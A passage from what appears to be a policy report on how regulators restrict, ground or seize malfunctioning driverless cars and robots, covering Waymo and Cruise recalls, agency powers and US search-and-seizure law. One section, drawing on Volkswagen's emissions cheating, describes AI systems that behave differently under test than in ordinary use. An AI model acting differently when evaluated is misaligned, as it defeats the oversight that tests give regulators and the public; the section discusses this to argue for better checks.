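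The June update may still have helped. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, and nobody has published how many closures its cars handled correctly before and after the update. A traffic break also differs from a construction zone. But officials couldn't have judged from the recall report whether the correction would work. The first version NHTSA received, on 17 June, only outlined the remedy. The July version listed the improvements but contained no test results.

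Waymo also kept its cars away from a hazard when it recalled them over flooded roads. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. An update can therefore restrict how a machine operates as well as repair it. A restriction is usually quicker to write than a repair, because a company can keep its cars out of heavy rain without knowing why they misjudge water.

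### Why tests can mislead

A simulator contains only the situations someone thought to include. Traffic breaks, in which a patrol car slows the traffic behind it, are common in California, but Hogan recalls being confused by his first one after moving there. He slowed down because the officer clearly did not want to be passed. An engineer who had never seen a traffic break might not think to simulate it, or might simulate an officer who drives more predictably than real ones do.

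A fault like Pony.ai's might also never appear in a simulator that differs from the car's own computer in something as small as how it rounds numbers. The gap between simulation and reality is likely to be wider for humanoids, because a simulator has to reproduce how a hand grips a wet plate or how a foot slips on a rug. A delivery robot is easier to simulate than a humanoid, but the people, dogs and bins around it are no easier.

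Even faithful tests say little about rare failures unless there are a great many of them. Suppose that cars meet *n* stopped school buses in a row without a mistake. If the true chance of a mistake is *p* each time, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

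Self-driving cars that have handled 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as three in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 stopped buses each school day would make an average of 1.5 mistakes a day. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed to estimate how high the failure rate could be. A simulator can run a million encounters overnight, but the estimate then applies to the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the one on the road.

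An audit becomes weaker evidence of safety when the software changes. An auditor who approved Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have examined software without the school-bus fault, but within about two months most of the fleet had that fault. Officials could insist on approving every release, but that would also delay urgent corrections. It would be better for the company to run each release through a fixed set of tests, including some that officials keep secret, and then install it on a few cars before the rest. Companies could skip the wait for an update that only makes the cars more cautious.

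Companies also control most of the data. Waymo had known of its first school-bus case since 22 September, but NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). A company's engineers decide what the machine records, how long to keep it and which events count as incidents. Even honest engineers may not think to log data that later turns out to be important.

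Officials in Austin didn't have to rely on Waymo for evidence of a violation, because the bus that its car passed on 12 January had several external cameras, including ones that film drivers who ignore the stop arms. An accident involving a household humanoid would rarely be filmed by an independent camera, and the only recording might be inside the robot.

### Machines that behave differently under test

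Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a machine that passed its official tests by behaving differently during them. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a set pattern of speeds. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported tests of diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment attached. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

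In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned on the full emissions controls only when these matched the laboratory procedure. On the road, some cars' emissions were up to 40 times the permitted level.

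After measurements of cars on real roads exposed the problem, regulators questioned Volkswagen, which offered technical explanations and a software recall that made little difference. The company admitted the truth only when the EPA and California's air regulator made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without a proper explanation.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, and nothing in the public record suggests that Waymo did anything similar. But an AI system could also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. If a robot is trained to score well in a simulator or on a test track, it may learn habits that depend on details found only there. Reading the code wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because no programmer would have written a line to detect a test. Unannounced checks in ordinary use are a better safeguard, especially when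 the evidence comes from cameras that don't belong to the company.

### Does physical action do any better?

Physical action doesn't find or repair the fault. California's order keeps Waymo's cars away from road workers, but it doesn't explain why the cars drove between the cones. A software fix can make every car in the fleet safer within two weeks, including those that police never encounter.

Keeping self-driving cars off the road can also lead to more deaths if they are safer than the human drivers who replace them. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeways and is weak evidence about the risk to road workers behind cones, but it is a good reason not to ground a whole fleet over a fault that affects one kind of road. California's restriction is well judged in this respect because it lets Waymo keep operating on city streets.

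The objection is convincing about repair but much weaker about the period before a repair is ready. In the school bus case, Waymo kept its cars running during the eight weeks it took to find and correct the first fault, then refused the district's request to keep them off the streets at certain times of day. That restriction would have suspended service for a few hours on school days, but it would also have prevented violations from causes nobody had identified yet, such as the remote agent's mistake.

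Updates can't fix every fault. New software won't recharge a flat battery, clean a camera or replace a worn brake, although it may be able to detect the problem and stop the machine. An attacker who controls a robot may be able to block both updates and stop commands. In these cases someone has to examine the machine itself.

Software remedies are also unusually easy for Waymo to apply, because it owns all its cars, knows which version each one is running and doesn't need a customer's permission to change it. Many delivery robots belong to the company that runs them, so they should be nearly as easy to update. Household humanoids and small drones will often belong to people who leave them switched off, ignore update notifications or bought them from a manufacturer that has since closed. For these, officials may have to rely more on banning sales, warning owners and collecting the machines.

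When a connected fleet has a serious fault, officials should restrict the dangerous activity as narrowly as they can, let the company develop a correction, and lift the restriction only when independent evidence shows that the correction works. Waymo's own restriction in May was suitably narrow, but its cars were back on the freeway nine days after the company began installing the update. A longer trial with staff at the wheel might have exposed the remaining problem with less risk to road workers.

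The table compares the main options, with speeds for fleets based largely on Waymo's recalls.

| Measure | Speed | Reach | Evidence gained | Reversibility | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software audit | Weeks to years | Every machine running the version examined | Often the cause, if the data are good | Nothing to reverse | Misses a fault that appears only on the road or in a later version |
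| Over-the-air update | Weeks to develop, then about two weeks to install | Every connected machine that accepts it | Little until the machines have been back in use for some time | Easy if the previous version was safe | Corrects one cause and leaves another |
| Operating restriction or grounding | About a day once someone decides | A whole fleet, within the authority's territory | Little about the cause | Easy | Comes too late, or ends before the correction has proved itself |
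| Stopping or moving a machine by hand | Minutes, if someone is there | One machine | What people at the scene see and film | Usually easy | Nobody can reach the machine or make it move |
| Seizure and examination | Hours to seize, weeks to examine | One machine | Damage, worn parts and stored data | The owner can have it back, perhaps months later | The important data are encrypted, overwritten or on the company's servers |

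## Which authorities can already take a machine out of service?

A regulator with the legal power to do so can take a whole fleet off the road in about a day, but these powers vary greatly between kinds of machine. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground every aircraft of one model within hours. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers household goods, would have to go to a judge to do the same with a dangerous robot. Useful points of comparison are who decides, how much danger they must show, whether a court must agree first and what ends the order.

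### California's permits

The California DMV's testing rules prohibit anyone from running a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and the regulations allow. A company therefore needs a permit from the DMV, which can withdraw it without asking a court.

In California, robotaxi companies need the DMV's permission to drive and the Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry passengers. Cities can't grant or refuse either one. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu described the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping. San Francisco had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting the cars expand, but the city could not impose those requirements itself.

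From 2018 until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. By the California Assembly Transportation Committee's count, it acted against just two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. Pony.ai lost its permit after the Fremont crash in 2021 and was driving in the state again by late 2022, with a safety driver on board.

### The Cruise case

In August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. Mission Local (2023) reported that nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped within two blocks in the North Beach neighbourhood the next day and held up traffic in all directions. A few days later a fire engine with its lights and sirens on hit a Cruise car at a junction, injuring the passenger. Cruise pointed out that the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light.

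The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, until the department finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action. Cruise agreed. The department had to ask because its regulations didn't mention fleet size. It also said it reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, which gave the company a strong reason to cooperate. If Cruise had refused, the department would have had to choose between stopping every driverless car and leaving them all on the road.

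At about 9:30 pm on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. Staying still would have been much safer, although a car should usually leave the traffic lane after a fault or a minor collision.

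Cruise staff met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise's staff said they had tried to play the whole recording in their meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had interfered. This may be true, but more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and any of them at the meetings could have told the officials about it in one sentence.

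Other regulators got the same incomplete account. A Cruise employee told the California Public Utilities Commission by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. In a video call with NHTSA, the part of the recording that showed the dragging failed to play. That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report.

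On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. The two main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. Cruise had five days to request a hearing. The department would have had to hold it within 21 days of the request, with the suspension still in force. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran under a suspended permit.

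The department could act without a court's approval, but it took 22 days to do so. It spent the first 11 days without the full footage and the next 11 deciding what to do. During that time, Cruise's cars could still have driven off with someone trapped underneath. The legal power to act immediately is of limited use when a regulator depends on the company to tell it what happened.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a similar crash, Fortune (2023) reported. The utilities commission fined Cruise the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Federal prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if Cruise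 met their conditions.

These two penalties total $612,500, which is very little for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension was far more serious, because Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension may not have been the only cause.

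### Smaller penalties since 2026

California's new deployment regulation lets the DMV reduce the number of driverless cars in an area, restrict where and in what weather they run, shorten their hours, or require a test driver or support staff on board. Before the regulation, the DMV had to negotiate limits like these with Cruise. The department used this kind of power in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

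The department must normally give 30 days' written notice and have one of ten listed reasons to restrict, suspend or revoke a deployment permit. The broadest reason is good cause to find an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Some of the others are administrative, such as failing to answer a request for information. The department can act immediately in nine situations, including when the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information, as Cruise did.

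A company that objects can have a hearing before the department's director or a department officer the director chooses. If the company asks within ten days, an ordinary order doesn't take effect until the hearing is over. An immediate order stays in force while the company waits. The department is therefore both accuser and judge, and a company that wants an independent decision has to go to court afterwards. This is reasonable when people are in danger and the department has to act quickly, but it is harder to justify when the company has only replied late to a letter.

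An order ends when the department is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem. The company submits the data, and the regulation does not require an independent test. The department would be wise to insist on one, because Waymo's school bus and freeway corrections both looked complete before the cars repeated the mistakes. The regulation also sets no deadline for the department's decision, so a company could wait months after fixing the fault.

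One of the nine grounds for immediate suspension is an open federal recall of the automated driving system, and the suspension may cover only the recalled cars. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes seems to have met this condition for its whole fleet, so, read literally, the rules would have let the department suspend every Waymo car in the state. That would have been excessive, since the fault concerns freeways, but it shows that even the more detailed rules leave much to officials' judgement.

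The regulation requires each car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but in the Cruise case the evidence that mattered came from after the collision. The department can ask for more data, but a company that met only the minimum might no longer have it. The recorder should keep running until the car has stopped for good and someone has checked underneath and around it.

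The rules also cover customer-owned driverless cars. The manufacturer must not let the automated driving system run on public roads until the car has the latest available safety updates. In effect, this takes each outdated car out of service automatically, without an official having to find it. The same rule would work well for household robots.

### Tickets for a car with no driver

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to write a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The regulation begins "Commencing July 1, 2026", and the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the same date. The Assembly committee's paper gives 1 January 2026, but this cannot be right because, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the section that created the notices could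 not take effect until the DMV had issued regulations, which it did in April.

The officer writes a notice listing the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review.

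This leaves the accused company to report itself. The Assembly committee complained that police don't have to send the department a copy and have no clear way to check that the company did. That is true when an officer stops the car. If the officer writes the notice without a stop, the regulation requires them to send copies to both the company and the department within 72 hours. Requiring the same after a stop would be simple.

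Companies face clearer consequences for failing to forward a notice than for the violation itself. A company that forwards a notice late can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according to the department's memo. The traffic violation carries no set penalty, and under the statute a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. The department has said repeated or severe violations may lead to enforcement action, up to loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

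The notices carry no fine, but a typical traffic fine wouldn't change how a company with thousands of cars behaves. The notices are more useful as evidence, because they come from police rather than from the company. Forty notices about closed lanes in one month would give the department good grounds for a restriction, and it wouldn't have to learn of the incidents from news reports.

### Texas and its cities

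A 2017 Texas law leaves the regulation of automated vehicles to the state and bars cities from imposing their own rules on how the vehicles operate. Austin could therefore log problems with them and question Waymo at a council meeting, but it couldn't cap the fleet or ban the cars from streets near schools.

Until recently, the state had little power to fill that gap. Senate Bill 2807, which became law in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The 2026 rules covered by EMS1 implement this system.

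There is a good argument for keeping this power with the state. A robotaxi that crosses three city boundaries on one trip can't easily follow three sets of rules, and a small city is unlikely to employ anyone who can evaluate a safety case. But state regulators aren't there to see a robotaxi block an ambulance, so a city could have the right to demand a decision from the state within, say, two days, but not the right to ground a fleet itself.

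Delivery robots rarely travel far, and in many places they run under a city permit. The city can end a delivery programme by withdrawing its permit, unless state law prevents it.

### What federal agencies can do

NHTSA, the best-known American vehicle regulator, is poorly equipped to stop a fleet. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, it can order a manufacturer to notify owners and remedy a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, but only after it investigates, announces an initial decision and lets the manufacturer respond. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA issues an order. If one disobeyed a final order, the government would have to sue.

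The statute also gives NHTSA no general power to order cars off the road while a manufacturer works on a remedy. In its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, the agency raised the possibility of a cease-and-desist power for imminent hazards, which Congress would have had to grant.

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from its safety standards, such as those without a steering wheel. In July 2026 it allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). NHTSA can change or end an exemption that is no longer in the public interest. A robotaxi with ordinary controls that meets the standards needs no exemption, so NHTSA has none to withdraw.

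The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates commercial lorries and buses, can act much faster. A roadside inspector can declare a lorry out of service if its condition is likely to cause an accident or breakdown, and nobody may drive it until it is repaired. The agency can also order a company, without court approval, to stop some or all of its operations if they are an "imminent hazard", meaning that they substantially increase the likelihood of serious injury or death unless they stop immediately. The agency must give the company an opportunity for review within ten days, and the order may restrict the company only as much as is necessary to remove the hazard.

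That last condition would suit robots of every kind. If a company's driverless lorries misjudge road works at night, an order could allow them to run only during the day. But the FMCSA's powers don't normally cover robotaxis, which are too light and carry too few passengers to count as commercial motor vehicles under its rules.

The FAA has the strongest powers. It can issue an order immediately, without notice, when it finds an emergency affecting air safety. It used this power on 13 March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States after two crashes abroad, and lifted the order 20 months later. Drones are legally aircraft, so the FAA could ground a faulty drone model in the same way.

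The FAA can also suspend an operator's certificate in an emergency. The operator then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. This is a better safeguard than California's, because the reviewer is independent of the regulator and the operator gets a quick answer. The FAA's powers are less effective for hobby drones, because it can forbid people to fly a model but can't easily find everyone who owns one.

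### Two inspectors, one danger

In the United States, an OSHA inspector who finds a warehouse robot about to crush someone can warn the workers and ask the employer to switch it off, but has no power to shut it down. If the employer refuses, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. The court can act without hearing the employer, but an order issued that way lasts no more than five days.

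An inspector from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) can immediately order everyone out of the affected part of a mine. The order stays in force until an inspector finds that the danger is gone, and the mine's operator can challenge it only afterwards. The two statutes define the danger in nearly the same way, as something that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm people before it could be corrected through normal procedures.

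The mine inspector's power to remove people and leave the machine where it is is relevant to AI because some mines already use driverless haul trucks. This is often the safest choice when nobody can reliably stop the machine, provided it can't leave the area. That condition holds for a driverless truck in a fenced pit, but may not for a humanoid robot in a warehouse with open loading doors.

Most employers would presumably switch off a robot that was about to hurt someone, if only to avoid being sued, so the weakness in OSHA's power matters when the employer honestly disagrees about the danger. Such disagreements are likely to be common with AI-controlled machines, because a fault may appear once and not return while the inspector is watching.

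### Proposals in Congress

Federal law already prevents states from setting their own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers, but states still control permits, traffic law and insurance. In July 2026, according to Fischer, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme with "preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". NHTSA also began work on a national performance standard for automated vehicles, with a three-year, $5 million partnership.

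One national standard would make it easier to build cars that work everywhere, and a company shouldn't need 50 safety cases. But Congress might cancel state permits without giving NHTSA the powers that go with them. California barred Waymo from its freeways without going to court. If a federal programme had replaced the state's permit, the remaining choices would have been a recall, a lawsuit or the company's cooperation. Congress could avoid this by leaving emergency restrictions to the states or by giving NHTSA a power like the FMCSA's.

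Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed a different kind of federal law that summer. Fischer describes his bill as the most comprehensive attempt so far to set federal rules for how driverless vehicles deal with emergency crews. It would extend something like California's 30-second hotline and two-minute geofencing rule to the whole country, with exclusion zones lasting up to 72 hours. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, but a fleet could keep blocking fire engines while its operator contested the fines.

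### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, a health and safety inspector who believes that a work activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect at once. OSHA inspectors lack this power. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but must normally obey the notice in the meantime. The inspector's power covers humanoid robots in factories without any special law on robots.

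Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises cars that can drive themselves safely and legally, and can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than beating the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The government announced in 2025 that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full authorisation system into force in the second half of 2027.

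The European Union treats most robots as products. National market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale, can order a company to correct a product, stop selling it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from users. They don't need a court's approval, but they must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is urgent. A country that acts against a product that poses a serious risk must alert the other EU countries, so a robot recalled in Germany may soon be off sale in Spain.

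Two newer laws will add to these powers. The Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027 and covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. The AI Act lets authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky AI system within 15 working days at most, or sooner if product law requires it. Its rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Neither law is designed for an emergency that lasts an hour. Cars have a separate approval system that also lets authorities restrict or recall dangerous models.

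About a month after Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). They also called for a review. The restrictions applied to rival companies even though the failure was Baidu's.

A freeze keeps the problem from growing while officials investigate, and passengers can still get a ride. But it does nothing about the cars already on the road, and in Wuhan around 100 were enough to cause trouble. A freeze makes most sense when the worry is how many machines might fail together, since a larger fleet needs more retrieval crews. It would be the wrong measure for a fault that makes each car dangerous.

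The table compares the main powers outside China.

| Who decides | Danger they must show | Court approval first? | How the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV, for driverless vehicles | Unreasonable risk, or an imminent hazard for immediate action | No | The department accepts that the company has fixed the problem |
| NHTSA, for vehicle recalls | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | No, but it must sue a company that refuses | The company provides a remedy, and the cars may run in the meantime |
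| FMCSA, for lorries and buses | A substantially higher likelihood of serious injury or death | No | Someone repairs the vehicle or removes the hazard |
| FAA, for aircraft and drones | An emergency affecting air safety | No | The FAA lifts it or a reviewer overturns it |
| CPSC, for household products | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury | Yes, for urgent action | The court decides |
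| OSHA, for most US workplaces | Likely death or serious harm before normal enforcement can work | Yes | The court's order expires or the court lifts it |
| MSHA, for mines | Nearly the same as OSHA | No | An inspector finds that the danger has gone |
| British workplace inspectors | A risk of serious personal injury | No | The employer removes the risk or a tribunal cancels the notice |
| EU market surveillance authorities | A serious risk, or a breach of product rules | No | The company corrects the product or a court overturns the order |

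### A dangerous humanoid at home

Suppose a popular household humanoid starts gripping people too hard after a software update. In the United States, no public authority could order them all switched off that day. OSHA doesn't cover families who employ domestic help, let alone those who own a robot. State vehicle departments have no role, and a humanoid doesn't need a permit to work in a home.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for the product. For an imminent hazard, it can ask a federal court to order a recall or let officials seize the robots. For a less urgent one, it can order a recall itself, but only after a formal hearing, which can take years. It usually negotiates a recall with the company instead. When a Peloton treadmill was pulling children underneath it in 2021, the commission publicly warned families with small children to stop using it. Peloton called the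 warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to a recall 18 days later.

A public warning is probably the commission's fastest tool, because it doesn't need a judge's approval. But it works only if owners hear it and obey, and a family that relies on the robot to lift an elderly parent out of bed may keep using it despite the risk. In Britain and the EU, officials could order a recall without going to court first, but the robot would remain in the home until its owner acted.

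The manufacturer could act much faster than any of these authorities by sending an update that loosened the grip or made every robot sit down. So the most useful new power for household humanoids would be to order the manufacturer to restrict a dangerous function at once, with an independent review within days, as in aviation. The order should allow exceptions for people who would be in danger without the robot. For one robot in one home, the owner is best placed to turn it off, and if they can't, they would have to call the police.

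### Does grounding a fleet cost lives?

The safety cost of replacing robotaxis with human drivers is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose a grounding removes 10 million miles of robotaxi travel and people drive all those miles instead. Suppose also that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 82% fewer, which is Waymo's own estimate of the difference:

10 × 4 × 0.82 ≈ 33 extra injury crashes

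Deaths are much rarer. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so even if the robotaxis never killed anyone, the grounding would cost:

10 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million = 0.12 deaths

A short grounding of a large fleet might therefore injure dozens of people but would be unlikely to kill anyone. These are probably overestimates, since some passengers would take a train or stay at home. The long-term harm could be much greater if a suspension put a company out of business and delayed a safer technology by years. About 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions each year, so even a small delay in reducing those deaths would do more harm than any single grounding.

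Waymo's advantage on injuries looks real, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. By the calculation used earlier for school buses, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven 61.5 million miles in California by September 2025. Philip Koopman has long criticised companies for claiming to save lives before they have driven enough miles to show it.

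Companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries and two with deaths in federal crash reports since 2021, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. These totals combine companies with very different records and don't show who was at fault.

The comparison with human drivers has other problems. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, while a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have taken a recent car driven by a sober professional. Crash statistics also leave out the harm that has worried cities most. If someone dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death isn't counted as a crash.

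These criticisms weaken the case against grounding but don't defeat it. Even if the true reduction in injury crashes were 50% rather than 82%, it would still be large, and a regulator that ignored it would hurt people. The better answer is that officials rarely have to choose between grounding the whole fleet and doing nothing. They can limit an order to the conditions in which the fault appears, such as heavy rain, as with California's freeway order.

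A full suspension was easier to defend in the Cruise case. Any Cruise car could have hit a pedestrian on any street, so no limit on place or hours would have removed the danger. Designing a narrower order would also have required reliable information, and the department had just learned that it couldn't rely on what the company told it. It still let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers, who could have stopped a car from driving off with someone underneath.

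People will plausibly accept more robotaxis if they believe someone can stop the dangerous ones. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in the second result.

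An order does more harm to safety the longer it lasts, so it would help to give each one a review date. California could require its DMV to decide within 30 days of receiving a company's evidence whether to lift a restriction, and to explain what is still missing if it does not.

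## When may officials seize, enter or destroy private property to stop a machine?

Suppose a humanoid household robot has gripped its owner's arm and won't let go. A neighbour hears screaming and calls the police. Officers break down the door, cut the robot's power and free the owner. They take the robot away, and a week later investigators want to read its memory to find out what went wrong.

American law requires separate justifications for seizing, entering and destroying private property. The officers can almost certainly enter and stop the robot without a warrant. Their authority to take it away once it has stopped is weaker, and they will usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to read its memory. The leading cases concern guns, poultry, coal mines and tear gas, so applying them to robots involves some guesswork.

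### Entering the house

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant from a judge to enter a home, but emergencies are an exception. In a criminal case, a warrant requires probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that police will find evidence of a crime.

The U.S. Supreme Court most recently ruled on that exception in *Case v. Montana* (2026). Police went to William Case's house after his former girlfriend reported that he had threatened suicide and that she had heard a pop on the phone, then silence. They knocked, shouted through a window and saw an empty holster inside, then went in about 40 minutes after arriving. The Court unanimously rejected Case's argument that they had needed probable cause, holding that officers need only an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously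 injured or about to be.

The Court reasoned that probable cause belongs to criminal investigations. That reasoning fits malfunctioning robots well, because a malfunction often isn't a crime. If officers needed probable cause, they might have to work out whether anyone had broken the law while the robot was still injuring its owner.

Screams through a door easily meet this standard. A harder case would be an automatic alert from the manufacturer that the robot's hand had registered too much force. If such alerts were often false, a single alert might not justify breaking into a silent house. Officers could look for more evidence, as the Montana police did, by knocking, telephoning and checking the windows.

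This exception covers danger to an occupant, so officers can't use it to enter an empty house where a robot is smashing up the kitchen. They could still enter to fight a fire or deal with a threat to the public, two other emergencies that Justice Kavanaugh listed in an earlier case. Otherwise they should phone the owner for permission.

Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Case* that the common law has long let private citizens enter a house to prevent serious physical harm, so the neighbour could have broken in too. The privilege doesn't apply if the rescuer knows that the person in danger doesn't want help. So if an owner shouts that he is fine and that nobody should touch his robot, officers have a reason to hesitate, unless they can see that he is badly hurt.

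Officers must also behave reasonably once inside, and may search only as far as the emergency and their own safety require. They can check the other rooms for injured people but can't go through the drawers. Even picking up the robot to read its serial number could be unlawful. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police entered a flat after someone fired a bullet through its floor, and an officer moved some stereo equipment to read the serial numbers. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment was a separate search that required probable cause.

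### After the robot has stopped

Police took two handguns from Edward Caniglia's home after he left for a psychiatric evaluation. A lower court approved this as "community caretaking", a phrase from an earlier case about the help police give motorists. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that caretaking duties don't give police a general power to enter homes and take things.

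A stopped robot is like Caniglia's guns because it could hurt someone later but isn't doing so now. Unlike a gun in an empty house, however, the robot may start moving again by itself, so officers can reasonably make sure that it stays off. They have a good argument for taking the whole robot if they can't remove or disconnect the battery, but a much weaker one if they can.

The simplest solution is to ask the owner for permission, and an owner the robot has injured will probably give it. If the robot is leased, the company that owns it can agree to its removal but can't let police into the customer's home.

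Without consent, officers need a warrant, which is easy to get if someone hacked the robot or ordered it to attack. If a software fault was the cause, there may have been no crime, and so no basis for a criminal warrant.

Inspection warrants could fill this gap. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco had prosecuted Roland Camara for refusing to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant, but made one easier to get. Inspectors can rely on reasonable standards for inspecting a whole area, such as the age of its buildings or the time since the last inspection, even if they don't suspect a violation in the particular home.

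By the same reasoning, a judge might let inspectors check every household robot of a model with a dangerous fault, but a legislature would first have to authorize an agency to do so. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can inspect factories, warehouses and other places that hold products for distribution, but not homes.

The "red flag" laws that Justice Alito's opinion in *Caniglia* mentions are another possible model. Under these laws, a court can order police to take guns from someone dangerous. A similar law for robots could let an officer describe the incident to a judge by telephone and get an order the same day. The judge should have to find that the robot is likely to hurt someone and that switching it off isn't enough.

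Officers don't have to enter anyone's home to reach a robot in the street. The Court wrote in *Caniglia* that "[w]hat is reasonable for vehicles is different from what is reasonable for homes", partly because police often have to deal with breakdowns and accidents on public roads. A humanoid robot can block a pavement or injure a passer-by much as a vehicle can, so police could reasonably remove one that had stopped there if nobody came to collect it.

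The land immediately around a house, including a front garden, shares the house's legal protection against warrantless searches. In *Collins v. Virginia* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an officer couldn't walk up a driveway without a warrant to search a motorcycle under a tarpaulin. Officers could still enter a front garden without a warrant if a robot were hurting someone there.

### Seizure before a hearing

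The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually requires the government to give owners notice and a hearing before it takes their property. But the Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency.

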